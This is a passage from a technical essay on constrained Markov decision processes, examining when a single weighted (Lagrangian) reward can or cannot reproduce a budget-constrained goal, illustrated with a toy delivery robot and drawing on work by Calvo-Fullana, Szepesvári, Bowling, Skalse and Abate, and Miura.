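The constrained optimum is at least somewhere among the policies that tie. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state this as an inclusion: every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the weighted reward at $\lambda^*$. The proof is short. Let $\pi^*$ be a constrained optimum with reward $V^*$. Since the duality gap is zero, $g(\lambda^*)=V^*$, and so

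$$V^*=g(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;L(\pi^*,\lambda^*)=V^*+\lambda^*\big(d-J_c(\pi^*)\big)\;\ge\;V^*.$$

The last step holds because $\pi^*$ is within budget. The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms are equal, and $\pi^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian.

The converse fails, and the same formula shows by how much. If $\pi$ is any maximiser at $\lambda^*$, its Lagrangian is $V^*$, which rearranges to

$$J_r(\pi)=V^*+\lambda^*\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

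When $\lambda^*$ is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted reward solves the constrained problem exactly when its cost equals the budget $d$. A maximiser that exceeds the budget has a higher original reward than the constrained optimum, and one that stays under budget has a lower one. Maximising the weighted reward can't separate the policies that meet the budget exactly from the other maximisers, because $d$ does not appear in that reward.

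In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that the optimal multiplier is enough to find the optimal policy, and explains it with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins as often as she loses whatever she plays, so always playing rock is a best response. But Bob could then exploit her by switching to paper, which she can prevent only by playing the uniform mix herself.

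The multiplier has Bob's role in the robot's problem. At $\lambda=4$ every policy has a Lagrangian of 7, but if $\lambda$ can respond to the policy, the Lagrangian falls without limit for a robot that always goes fast and to 6 for one that always goes slow. Only the policy that goes fast on a quarter of trips has a Lagrangian of 7 at every multiplier. A policy and a multiplier form a saddle point when neither can improve by changing alone, and a constrained optimum has to be the policy in such a pair. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, where they call it "defective" to treat the problem as an ordinary MDP by fixing a multiplier, even the optimal one.

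### Why no other reward would do

For some constrained MDPs, no reward that depends only on the original states and actions, whether or not it is a weighted sum, can guarantee that its optimal policies solve the constrained problem. These constrained MDPs have no deterministic optimum, but every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, whatever its reward function. Any such reward therefore has at least one optimal policy that does not solve the constrained problem.

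If a randomized policy is optimal in an ordinary MDP, then all the actions it sometimes takes in a state it visits must be equally good, because otherwise it could improve by dropping the worse ones. Always taking any one of these actions is therefore optimal too. Suppose the robot's owner assigns a reward of $a$ to a fast trip and $b$ to a slow one. Going fast a quarter of the time is optimal only if $a=b$, but then every policy earns the same reward, so the reward can't single out the policy she wants.

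Any reward is a linear function on the polytope of occupancy measures, so it reaches its maximum at some corner, where the policy is deterministic. A budget constraint cuts the polytope, and the best point on the cut is often partway along an edge. A linear function that is highest at such a point must be constant along that edge, so both endpoints have the same value as that point.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained MDPs often have randomized solutions. The conclusion depends on leaving the state unchanged. If the state also recorded past damage, for instance, the reward could differ between a robot that has used up its allowance and one that hasn't.

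### One reward for many starting points

In the two-state process from Szepesvári, the best policy depends on $\beta$, the probability that the agent starts on the left, but the weighted reward does not depend on $\beta$.

That reward is $1-\lambda$ for moving from left to right, 0 for staying on the left and $1+\lambda$ for being on the right. For any $\beta$ between a half and 1, the dual function is

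$$g(\lambda)=\beta\max(1-\lambda,\,0)+(1-\beta)(1+\lambda).$$

The dual function falls until $\lambda=1$ and rises afterwards, so $\lambda^*=1$ and the optimal value is $2(1-\beta)$. At that multiplier the three rewards are 0, 0 and 2, whatever the value of $\beta$. But the best policy's probability of staying on the left rises from 0 towards 1 as $\beta$ goes from a half to 1. The same weighted reward therefore applies to all of these policies, and it ranks none of them above the others.

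Selecting the wrong policy causes a larger error here than for the robot. At $\beta=0.75$ the constrained optimum earns 0.5. An agent that always stays is within budget but earns only 0.25. An agent that always moves earns 1 but exceeds the budget of zero by 0.5.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which the multipliers are even less informative. An agent must monitor two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with a neutral area $R_0$ between them. From $R_0$ it must move to one of the two regions. From either region it can stay or return to $R_0$. In the long run, it must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$.

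The targets take up two thirds of the time, so the best outcome is for the agent to spend a third of its time in each place. It achieves this by choosing each of its two available moves with probability 1/2, wherever it is.

Up to a constant, the weighted reward is 1 for a step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for a step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for a step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the agent earns the most by being in $R_0$ every other step. That leaves half its time for $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, but the targets require two thirds. If the weights differ and the larger is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight and never visits the other. The optimal multipliers are $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, at which every step earns the same reward. The inclusion result still holds there, but only trivially, because every policy maximizes the weighted reward.

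Calvo-Fullana and colleagues don't discuss equal weights above 1. In that case the agent still settles in one region for good, but it doesn't matter which. If it chooses by coin toss, it spends half its time in each region in expectation, which meets both targets. In every actual run, though, it leaves one region unwatched forever. This policy also spends no time in $R_0$ in the long run, so it isn't optimal, and their conclusion still holds.

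### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

Meeting the constraints usually requires randomizing in only a few states. With $n$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most $n$ states, a result that Szepesvári credits to Altman's book. The linear program has one flow equation for each state and one inequality for each constraint, and a corner solution has no more positive entries than the program has rows. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one positive entry, for the action taken there, which leaves at most $n$ entries for additional actions. A robot with a thousand states and one damage limit therefore needs to randomize in at most one state.

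That result is for discounted problems. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the same bound for long-run averages, provided that under every deterministic stationary policy there is only one set of states in which the agent can end up staying. The monitoring problem does not meet this condition, because an agent that stays in whichever region it reaches can end up in $R_1$ or in $R_2$.

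The bound fails there as well. Suppose the agent goes from $R_0$ to $R_1$ with probability $r$. To spend equal time in all three states, it must leave each as often as it arrives, so it must leave $R_1$ with probability $r$ and $R_2$ with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were 0 or 1, an agent starting in $R_0$ would never reach one of the states. So every stationary optimum randomizes in all three states, although there are only two constraints.

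With discounting, the bound of two holds again, but the designer might not like the resulting policy. Let $\gamma=0.99$ and let the agent start in $R_0$. One optimal policy goes from $R_0$ to $R_2$ with probability 1/99 and otherwise to $R_1$. From $R_1$ it stays with probability 2/99 and otherwise returns to $R_0$. It never leaves $R_2$. Its discounted time is exactly a third in each place, but the agent moves between $R_0$ and $R_1$ only for a while before it enters $R_2$ and never visits either of them again.

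Limiting the number of states in which a policy randomizes also doesn't limit how many times it randomizes. The delivery robot has one state and tosses a coin on every trip for as long as it runs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* points out that a randomized stationary policy may need infinitely many randomizations over time, and describes other optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the randomness in any single run.

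### When the weighted reward does work

If only one policy maximises the weighted reward at $\lambda^*$, the inclusion result guarantees that that policy is the constrained optimum. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the same point, and a small change to the robot shows that this case isn't unusual.

Give the robot a speed dial $v$ that runs from 0 to 1. Let the reward be $6+4v$ and the damage $v^2$, so that the two ends of the dial are the old slow and fast trips. With the limit still at 0.25, the best policy sets the dial to 1/2 every time. It earns 8, more than the 7 available from mixing the extremes, because damage grows faster than speed. The optimal multiplier happens to be 4 again, and the weighted reward is

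$$6+4v-4v^2,$$

which has a single maximum at $v=1/2$. An engineer who trains on this reward gets the right robot. Small errors in the multiplier are also fairly harmless. At $\lambda=4.1$ the best setting is about 0.488 and the damage about 0.238, whereas the two-speed robot would have jumped to always going slow.

Much of the practical success of hand-set penalties may come from problems like this one, where actions vary continuously and costs curve upward. In such problems, designers can also follow the common robotics practice of training with random variation in the actions and removing it for deployment. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of removing this variation, assuming that rewards and costs change smoothly with the policy. For the robot with a dial, removing a random wobble with a standard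 deviation of 0.05 lowers average damage by 0.0025 and leaves average reward unchanged. The two-speed robot lacks this smoothness, so if its designer trains it to go fast a quarter of the time and then keeps only the likelier action, it always goes slow.

Another exception arises when the limit is close to the lowest or highest attainable cost. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) argues informally that one objective then dominates and the problem is nearly an ordinary MDP. Its experiment with a simulated walker that had to keep its height below a limit showed this at limits of 0.1 and 1.0. The two-speed robot example is consistent with this. With a limit of 0.01, the constrained optimum earns 6.04, so a robot that always goes slow gives up very little reward. With a limit of zero, it gives up none, and any multiplier above 4 makes always going slow the unique optimum.

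### Breaking the tie by hand

With one constraint, a defender of scalar reward could reply, largely correctly, that ties are easy to break. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves for its own problem that the optimal policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies. This is typical, probably because the budget cuts an edge that joins two deterministic policies.

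The recipe is to solve the weighted problem just below $\lambda^*$ and just above it. The lower multiplier gives a policy with some cost $c_1$ over the budget, and the higher one a policy with some cost $c_0$ under it. If the multipliers are close enough to $\lambda^*$, both policies are also maximisers at $\lambda^*$ itself. The designer then follows the costlier policy with probability

$$q=\frac{d-c_0}{c_1-c_0}.$$

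The mixture still maximises the weighted reward and its cost is exactly $d$, so it solves the constrained problem. For the robot, $q=(0.25-0)/(1-0)=1/4$.

But $q$ depends on the budget and on separate measurements of cost, and the weighted reward contains neither. An engineer who does this uses scalar rewards first, then the original constraint to finish the solution. This supports the claim that an algorithm that maximises only scalar rewards can be made to solve constrained problems, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim about a single reward.

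The recipe is also less help with several constraints. In the monitoring problem every policy ties at the optimal multipliers, so choosing among the tied policies is the original problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues draw the general lesson that finding the right maximiser can be as hard as solving the constrained problem directly. (Ding and colleagues avoid ties by adding a small term that makes the saddle point unique, at the price of a slightly different objective.)

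### Settling for nearly the best

Few trained systems are exactly optimal, and a policy that is nearly optimal for the weighted reward can be far from the constrained optimum. At $\lambda=4.01$, a fast trip has a weighted reward of 5.99 and a slow one 6. A robot that always goes fast is therefore within 0.01 of the best weighted reward, yet it does four times the permitted damage. Near a tie, being almost optimal for the weighted reward hardly limits the damage a policy can do. This seems to me a more serious problem in practice than the exact tie, since a learning algorithm rarely lands on $\lambda^*$ but often comes close to it.

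A better standard is to come close to the best value in the constrained problem. McMahan's algorithm meets this standard by swapping the objective and the constraint, so that it minimises cost subject to earning at least a target reward. It also adds to the state the amount the agent still has to earn. In the four-trip version of the robot's problem, with a target of 28, the robot still has to earn 18 after its one fast trip, which it can do without damage by making three slow trips.

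The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with a single cost to minimise, so a designer who accepts a nearly optimal policy can have a reduction of sorts. But this reduction requires a larger state, and no choice of $\lambda$ on the original state would provide it. McMahan also compares against the best deterministic policy, which can perform much worse than the best randomized one.

### Setting a very large penalty

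Many engineers would simply make damage very expensive. At $\lambda=100$ a fast trip is worth $-90$, the robot always goes slow, and the owner's limit is safe. With one constraint this works in general. Let $\pi$ maximise the weighted reward at some $\lambda>\lambda^*$. Because $\lambda^*$ minimises the dual function,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=g(\lambda)\;\ge\;g(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;L(\pi,\lambda^*).$$

The difference between the two Lagrangians, $(\lambda-\lambda^*)(d-J_c(\pi))$, therefore can't be negative. Because $\lambda>\lambda^*$, this means that $\pi$ is within budget. The owner already knows that $\lambda^*$ is at most 16, so a penalty of 17 gives her the same guarantee as 100.

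With the large penalty, her robot earns a reward of 6 instead of 7. It would still earn 6 if she raised the limit to 0.9, where the constrained optimum earns 9.6. A large penalty selects the best policy for an owner who tolerates no damage. If that is close enough to what she wants, the penalty is a sensible choice and simpler than any method that uses a budget.

The loss can be much worse when every useful action does some damage. Suppose a slow trip does 0.1 damage and the robot can also stay at the depot, earning nothing and doing no damage. Within the limit of 0.25, the best policy goes fast on a sixth of trips and slow on the rest, and earns about 6.67. At $\lambda=100$ a slow trip is worth $6-10=-4$, so the robot never leaves the depot. With any penalty between about 4.4 and 60, it would make slow deliveries instead.

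With several constraints, large penalties may not even produce a feasible policy. In the monitoring problem with a weight of 100 on each region, an agent that stays in $R_1$ forever collects 100 per step, as much as any policy can in the long run, but never visits $R_2$. The weighted sum rewards surplus time in one region at the same rate as it penalizes missing time in the other, so the agent can still make up for missing one target by exceeding the other, even if both weights are raised together.

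### When randomizing is the objection

The owner may not want the randomized policy, though the argument so far assumes that she should. If the robot goes fast at random on a quarter of its trips, it will go fast at least twice on about 26% of four-trip days. If it instead decides at random on its first day whether to go fast on every trip or on none, with a 1/4 chance of always going fast, its expected damage is still 0.25 per trip, but a quarter of such robots will exceed the limit for their whole working lives. Szepesvári doubts that many users would be happy with solutions that randomize between policies.

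Part of this complaint is about the constraint itself. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that runs out of fuel. A limit on expected fuel use allows this on some journeys. A designer who can't accept that needs a limit that holds in every possible run, and removing the coin toss isn't enough to guarantee this because the environment can be random too.

If the owner insists on a fixed rule, the argument from deterministic optima no longer counts against scalar reward. Any deterministic policy is the only optimum of some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. But the weighted reward may still fail to select the best fixed rule. For example, a medium speed that earns 6.5 and does 0.2 damage would be the best fixed rule within the limit of 0.25, but at every multiplier either fast or slow has a higher weighted reward.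 To write a reward that selects medium speed, the owner would have to stop weighing damage against deliveries at a fixed rate, and she could write the simplest such reward only if she already knew that medium speed was best.

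## Checking that a reward can rank policies as the constraint does

A reward can make the right policy optimal and still rank the other policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies. They point out that a globally optimal policy is usually out of reach in robotics, for example, so the reward must also correctly rank the suboptimal policies that training might produce.

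The delivery robot's owner has given only part of such an ordering. Her limit of 0.25 seems to mean that policies within it rank by reward, and all of them rank above policies that exceed it. Skalse and Abate fill in the rest by ranking policies that miss a threshold by how close they come to it, so among policies that exceed the robot's limit, less damage is better.

| Share of fast trips | Average reward | Rank under the limit | Weighted reward, $\lambda=3$ | Weighted reward, $\lambda=5$ |
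|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

With a multiplier of 3, the policies within the limit are in the right order, but always going fast ranks above all of them. With a multiplier of 5, every policy within the limit ranks above every policy that breaks it, and the violators are in the right order, but the policies within the limit are in reverse order. With a multiplier of 4, all five tie. No other choice of rewards for fast and slow trips reproduces the owner's ranking, because the average reward always rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as the share of fast trips grows. In her ranking, policies get better as the share rises to a quarter, but any higher share is worse than no fast trips.

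### The axioms behind expected reward

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some number. Bowling and colleagues apply their axioms to histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good. For any lotteries A, B and C, the four axioms are:

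- Completeness: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. A person may be indifferent but must have some view.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
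- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four conditions exactly when we can assign each history a utility $u$ such that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. A designer can then set the reward at each step to the resulting change in utility, but this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

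To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest experience, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time. If the same transition $t$ comes before two possible futures, it must scale the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, that doesn't depend on the futures. When the factor is 1, for example, someone who faces two equally likely futures must not care which of them the extra step delays. Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ for which

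$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the expected value of $u$ ranks all lotteries correctly. Here $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ in front. The discount can vary between transitions, so the theorem covers average-reward and episodic tasks as well as ordinary discounting.

Since the theorem works in both directions, a goal that violates even one axiom has no Markov reward. If it violates only the axiom about time, it still has a reward that depends on the history, so a designer could add the missing history to the state. A goal that violates independence or continuity has no such reward, because every expected utility satisfies both axioms.

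### Independence and continuity for the robot

Bowling and colleagues show by example that constrained goals can break both of these axioms. We can show the same thing with simpler numbers using the robot. If it makes a single trip, the only possible histories are a fast trip and a slow one.

Always going slow is better than always going fast, because always going fast breaks the limit. Now mix each policy with going slow, at weights of 20% and 80%. Mixing slow with slow changes nothing, so that robot still earns 6. The other robot goes fast on 20% of trips, earns 6.8 and does 0.2 damage, which is within the limit. It is therefore the better of the two:

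$$\text{slow}\succ\text{fast},\qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.2\,\text{fast}+0.8\,\text{slow}\;\succ\;0.2\,\text{slow}+0.8\,\text{slow}.$$

This reversal violates independence. It happens because the limit applies to average damage, so the lower damage from slow trips can offset the higher damage from fast ones.

The constraint's ranking violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the best option is the constrained optimum, which earns 7, the middle one is always slow, and the worst is always fast. A mixture that puts weight $q$ on the optimum and the rest on always fast does $1-0.75q$ damage on average, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 for every $q$ below 1. Even at $q=0.99$, the damage is 0.2575 and the mixture ranks below always slow. At $q=1$, the mixture is the optimum and ranks above always slow, so no mixture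 is exactly as good as always slow.

(In the continuity example that Bowling and colleagues print, they count as infeasible a history that their independence example needs to be feasible, and they mix the middle and worst options instead of the best and worst. The robot's numbers show that the conclusion holds anyway.)

The failure of continuity is easier to dismiss. Few owners would regard 0.2575 as a disaster when 0.25 is acceptable, so the sharp cutoff may be a poor description of what they want. Suppose this owner instead scores a policy by its average reward minus 20 for each unit of average damage above 0.25. A mixture of 11/12 optimum and 1/12 always fast now scores 6, the same as always slow, and continuity holds. But independence still fails. Always fast scores $-5$, well below always slow, yet going fast on 20% of trips scores 6.8, which is higher than always slow. The penalty depends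 on the average over trips, so no reward for individual trips can reproduce it.

### Only weighted sums are candidates

Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion without axioms. They consider an MDP with several rewards and an objective that ranks policies using only their expected totals on those rewards. They ask whether a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking when the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor stay the same. They prove that if such a reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also produces that ranking.

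The proof uses the fact that a policy's total on any reward is a linear function of its occupancy measure. If two policies have the same totals on all the original rewards, the objective ranks them equally, so the new reward must give them equal totals. The new total therefore changes only when the original totals change, and a linear function with that property must be a linear combination of them. Skalse and Abate compare this with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi. Under that theorem, a group whose preferences follow expected utility and depend only on its members' expected utilities must maximise a weighted sum of those utilities. In the robot's problem, deliveries and damage correspond to the group's members.

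For a constrained problem, the original rewards are $r$ and $-c$. The only candidates are therefore the rewards $r-\lambda c$ that Lagrangian relaxation already provides, apart from rescaled versions and odd cases that give $r$ zero or negative weight. If no weighted sum of $r$ and $-c$ ranks the policies correctly, no other reward on the same states and actions will.

Skalse and Abate derive that no Markov reward gives the constrained ordering except in degenerate cases, where every policy meets the threshold, no policy does better than just reach it, or the reward and the constraint already rank all policies identically. With a damage limit of 1, the robot can't break the limit, and the original reward gives the right order. With a limit of 0, a reward that only penalizes damage is enough. If the robot had two harmless speeds, however, that reward would rank them equally, while the owner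 wants the one that earns more. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove a related result, that no reward that stays fixed over time can capture a wider class of goals that includes constrained ones.

Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the order of all policies, so it doesn't rule out a reward with the right optimum. The robot with a speed dial $v$ has such a reward, $6+4v-4v^2$, which is highest at the constrained optimum of $v=1/2$. But settings of 0.4 and 0.6 both score 6.96, although the faster one does 0.36 damage and breaks the limit. The faster setting also scores higher than $v=0$, which stays within the limit. An engineer whose training run ends near the optimum can't tell from the score whether the robot is slightly slower than it needs to be or is doing nearly 50% more damage than the owner allows.

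### Several rewards with a floor for each

The natural alternative is to keep the rewards separate, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) examines what this adds. In Miura's version, a task consists of a finite set of acceptable policies and a finite set of unacceptable ones. The designer may use any number of rewards and sets a minimum expected total for each. Acceptable policies must meet every minimum, and unacceptable ones must miss at least one. This covers only the feasibility half of a constrained MDP, because no objective is maximised.

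Miura shows that suitable rewards and floors exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a mixture of those of acceptable policies. A single reward with one floor is enough exactly when no mixture of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures equals a mixture of the unacceptable policies' measures. If all the policies are deterministic, several rewards with floors always suffice, provided no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one, because the occupancy measures of deterministic policies lie at corners of the polytope and a corner isn't a mixture of other points.

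Miura's main example has two states with two actions in each. The acceptable policies take different actions in the two states, and the unacceptable ones take the same action in both. No Markov reward makes the acceptable pair optimal without making the other pair optimal too. Miura instead counts how often the agent takes the second action, and requires the discounted total to be between 2 and 8, out of a maximum of 10. Of these four policies, only the two acceptable ones fall within this range.

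For the robot, suppose that going fast on a quarter of trips is acceptable, but always going fast and always going slow are not. The acceptable policy is a mixture of the other two, so one reward with one floor can't separate it from both. The owner could separate them by requiring a reward of at least 7 and damage of at most 0.25, but she would have to know in advance that 7 is the highest reward attainable within the damage limit. If she only wants to separate policies within the limit from policies over it, she needs just one reward, the negative of damage, with a floor of $-0.25$. In that case, an ordinary reward lacks only the floor.

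Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressive power means giving up at least one axiom, and Miura agrees that his tasks can violate independence. In the two-state example, an agent could toss a coin once to choose between always taking the first action and always taking the second. Its expected total is 5, so it satisfies both limits, though neither policy does alone. This would hardly satisfy someone who wanted the agent to vary its actions, since in every run it repeats one action forever.

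Bowling and colleagues instead treat the same example as a preference between histories that violates their axiom about time, and they cite later work that resolves the problem by enlarging the state. But a list of acceptable deterministic policies doesn't specify how to judge mixtures of them. If the limits apply to expected totals, the independence axiom fails, and no reward can reproduce the ranking even with a larger state. If the designer judges each history by whether the actions varied, a reward that depends on the history may be enough.

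### Whether a constrained problem gives a full ranking

A defender of scalar reward might object that the owner never ranked all the policies. She named a limit and something to maximise within it, and Skalse and Abate supplied the rest of the ordering. The arguments about independence and continuity don't require that full ordering, since they don't depend on how policies that break the limit rank against each other. But they do require every policy within the limit to rank above every policy over it.

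The owner could reject even that and say that policies over the limit have no rank. The original reward then ranks all the remaining policies correctly, and the limit would restrict which policies the robot may choose without affecting which are better. This position is coherent and probably close to how many engineers think of a constraint. But it doesn't help the reduction, because a robot that maximises the original reward always goes fast, so something other than the reward still has to enforce the limit.

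Leaving policies over the limit unranked doesn't satisfy the axioms either, since it violates completeness by design. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, as Bowling and colleagues mention, but dropping that axiom still leaves a violation of independence. Independence requires a preference between two options to hold when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Going fast on 20% of trips is better than always going slow. If the owner mixes each equally with always going fast, she gets robots that go fast on 60% and 50% of trips. Both are over the limit, so neither is ranked above the other.

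A learning algorithm also can't leave these cases unranked. If the robot starts training by always going fast, the algorithm has to treat some changes as improvements before it reaches any policy within the limit. Abel and colleagues measure progress on an ordering task by how high the learner's current policy ranks, which would give no measure of progress while the robot is over the limit. In practice, the training method determines which changes count as improvements. Skalse and Abate's ordering would favour any reduction in damage, whereas a weighted reward favours a reduction only if it is worth more than the lost deliveries.

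### Whether a budget is a coherent goal

Two responses are compatible with the mathematics. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, assumes that people want to solve constrained problems, so the failure of these problems to fit an ordinary MDP counts against the narrow reading of the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues conclude instead that constrained MDPs don't always fit their notion of a goal. They also give an argument based on a weaker axiom, which they call sequential consistency, so their conclusion doesn't rest on their definition of a goal alone. Under this axiom, which of two ways to continue after a history is better can't depend on whether that history was certain or only one of several possibilities.

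A budget breaks this axiom when, for example, the robot's street is sometimes closed. Suppose the street is closed on three mornings in four, and on those mornings the robot stays at the depot, earns nothing and does no damage. The owner applies her limit of 0.25 to the average damage over all mornings. A robot that goes fast whenever the street is open averages exactly 0.25 damage and earns 2.5, compared with 1.5 for going slow, so going fast is better. If the street were certain to be open, going fast would do 1 unit of damage, which is over the limit, so going slow would be better. The better speed on an open street therefore depends on how likely the street was to be closed.

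Bowling and colleagues think someone may reasonably reject independence but will find it much harder to reject sequential consistency. They compare such reversals to a familiar inconsistency in people, who may prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, yet take the \$100 when the hundredth day arrives.

How convincing this is depends on what the owner is averaging over. If she runs a thousand robots, or one robot for a thousand mornings, some streets will actually be closed and damage will be avoided there, so it makes sense to use the allowance where the streets are open. A firm with an annual repair budget reasons this way. But if there is only one trip and a pedestrian is in the open street, the fact that the street was probably going to be closed hardly helps the pedestrian. A limit on expected cost is therefore much easier to defend as a shared allowance than as protection for each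 person a robot might hit.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem on its own terms but argue from biology that constrained goals are real goals. They concede that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that the state can absorb weights that vary with context. But they argue that physiological variables have lethal limits, so a drive works as a minimum to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a "survival budget", which they treat as a constrained MDP that can violate independence. They also argue that completeness fails for evolution as a whole, since no common scale ranks organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers.

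Lethal limits support the idea of a survival budget less than Hamidi and Deacon suggest. An animal dies when its actual temperature goes too high, not when its expected temperature does, and an ordinary reward that ends at death can describe this without a constraint. A cap on the probability of death would limit an expectation, but it isn't obvious why an animal should have a cap when it could trade food against risk at a rate that reflects its chances of reproducing. Organisations are a better example because they do set budgets.

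Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe the disagreement in terms that don't require choosing a side. They compare a reward function to an expression in a language, and the preference it induces over policies to the meaning of that expression. Two different rewards can then have the same meaning, and some preferences may not be expressible as a Markov reward. Their survey of goal languages lists constrained objectives, along with lexicographic and risk-sensitive ones, as more expressive than Markov reward but still solvable with dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation that makes ordinary rewards convenient. They leave open which axioms, if any, a goal should obey. Abel also co-wrote the 2023 paper with Bowling, so he seems comfortable counting a constrained objective as a goal.

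The robot's owner might still accept the argument from sequential consistency and decide to obey the axioms. She would then have to set a penalty for damage, but no penalty would make going fast on a quarter of trips better for her than every other policy. The reward would describe a goal she had adopted in place of her budget.

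## Recovering the constrained optimum with multipliers that change

The delivery robot goes fast on every trip while the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 4, and slow on every trip while it is above 4. Its owner wants neither policy, but if $\lambda$ moves back and forth across 4, the robot mixes fast and slow trips, and with the right timing it goes fast on exactly a quarter of them. At every moment it still follows a policy that an ordinary scalar-reward method can find.

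Two other constructions look similar but enforce different kinds of limits. One gives each state its own multiplier, so a limit can hold in every state. The other adds the cost so far to the state, so a limit can apply to each individual run.

### A multiplier that keeps moving after training

The algorithm of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues has a training phase and an operating phase. In training, the policy takes the current state and a multiplier as inputs, and learns to maximise the weighted reward for whatever multiplier it receives. Any reinforcement learning method can train this policy, because the multiplier stays fixed within each training problem. The budget has no effect on what the policy learns, so the owner could later lower her limit from 0.25 to 0.1 without retraining the robot.

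The budget matters in operation, which consists of epochs of $T_0$ steps each. After epoch $k$ the algorithm compares the average cost per step that it measured, $\hat c_k$, with the budget per step, $d$, and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat c_k-d)\big\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how strongly the multiplier reacts. (Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write their limits as floors, so their formula has the opposite sign.)

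Suppose each of the robot's epochs is one trip, $\eta$ is 1 and the multiplier is currently 3.9. A slow trip is always worth 6.

| Trip | Multiplier before | Weighted reward of going fast | Choice | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 6.1 | Fast | 4.65 |
| 2 | 4.65 | 5.35 | Slow | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 5.6 | Slow | 4.15 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 5.85 | Slow | 3.9 |

The multiplier on the fifth trip is the same as on the first, so the pattern repeats and the robot goes fast on every fourth trip. It earns 28 over four trips, or 7 per trip, and does 0.25 damage per trip on average. This is the constrained optimum, and the robot reaches it without choosing its speed at random.

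This works because the multiplier is a memory. As long as it stays above zero, repeated updates give

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_0+\eta\,\big(\text{damage so far}-0.25\,k\big),$$

so it records how far the robot has overspent its allowance. The one-state model had no place for this information. The floor at zero makes the memory incomplete, since it limits how much credit the robot can save up by underspending. (A robot that starts with $\lambda=0$ would go fast six times in a row before its first slow trip, so the early overspending can be considerable.)

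### What the guarantee covers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost stays within every budget with probability one, and that the long-run expected reward is at least $V^*-\eta B^2/2$. Here $V^*$ is the constrained optimum and $B$ is the largest possible difference between the cost of a step and its budget.

Both parts follow from the update rule. Let $x_k=\hat c_k-d$ be the overspending in epoch $k$. Squaring the update gives

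$$\lambda_{k+1}^2\;\le\;\lambda_k^2+2\eta\,\lambda_k x_k+\eta^2B^2 .$$

If we add this up over $K$ epochs, the squares in the middle cancel. The final square can't be negative, so

$$-\frac1K\sum_{k}\lambda_k x_k\;\le\;\frac{\eta B^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda_0^2}{2\eta K}.$$

The policy used in epoch $k$ maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda_k$, so its average reward is $g(\lambda_k)+\lambda_k x_k$. The dual function $g$ is never below $V^*$. Averaging over epochs then gives the bound on reward, since the term with $\lambda_0$ disappears as $K$ grows. If the agent's cost kept exceeding the limit by some fixed amount, the multiplier would grow indefinitely. But high multipliers make the agent choose policies with lower cost, which bring the multiplier down again.

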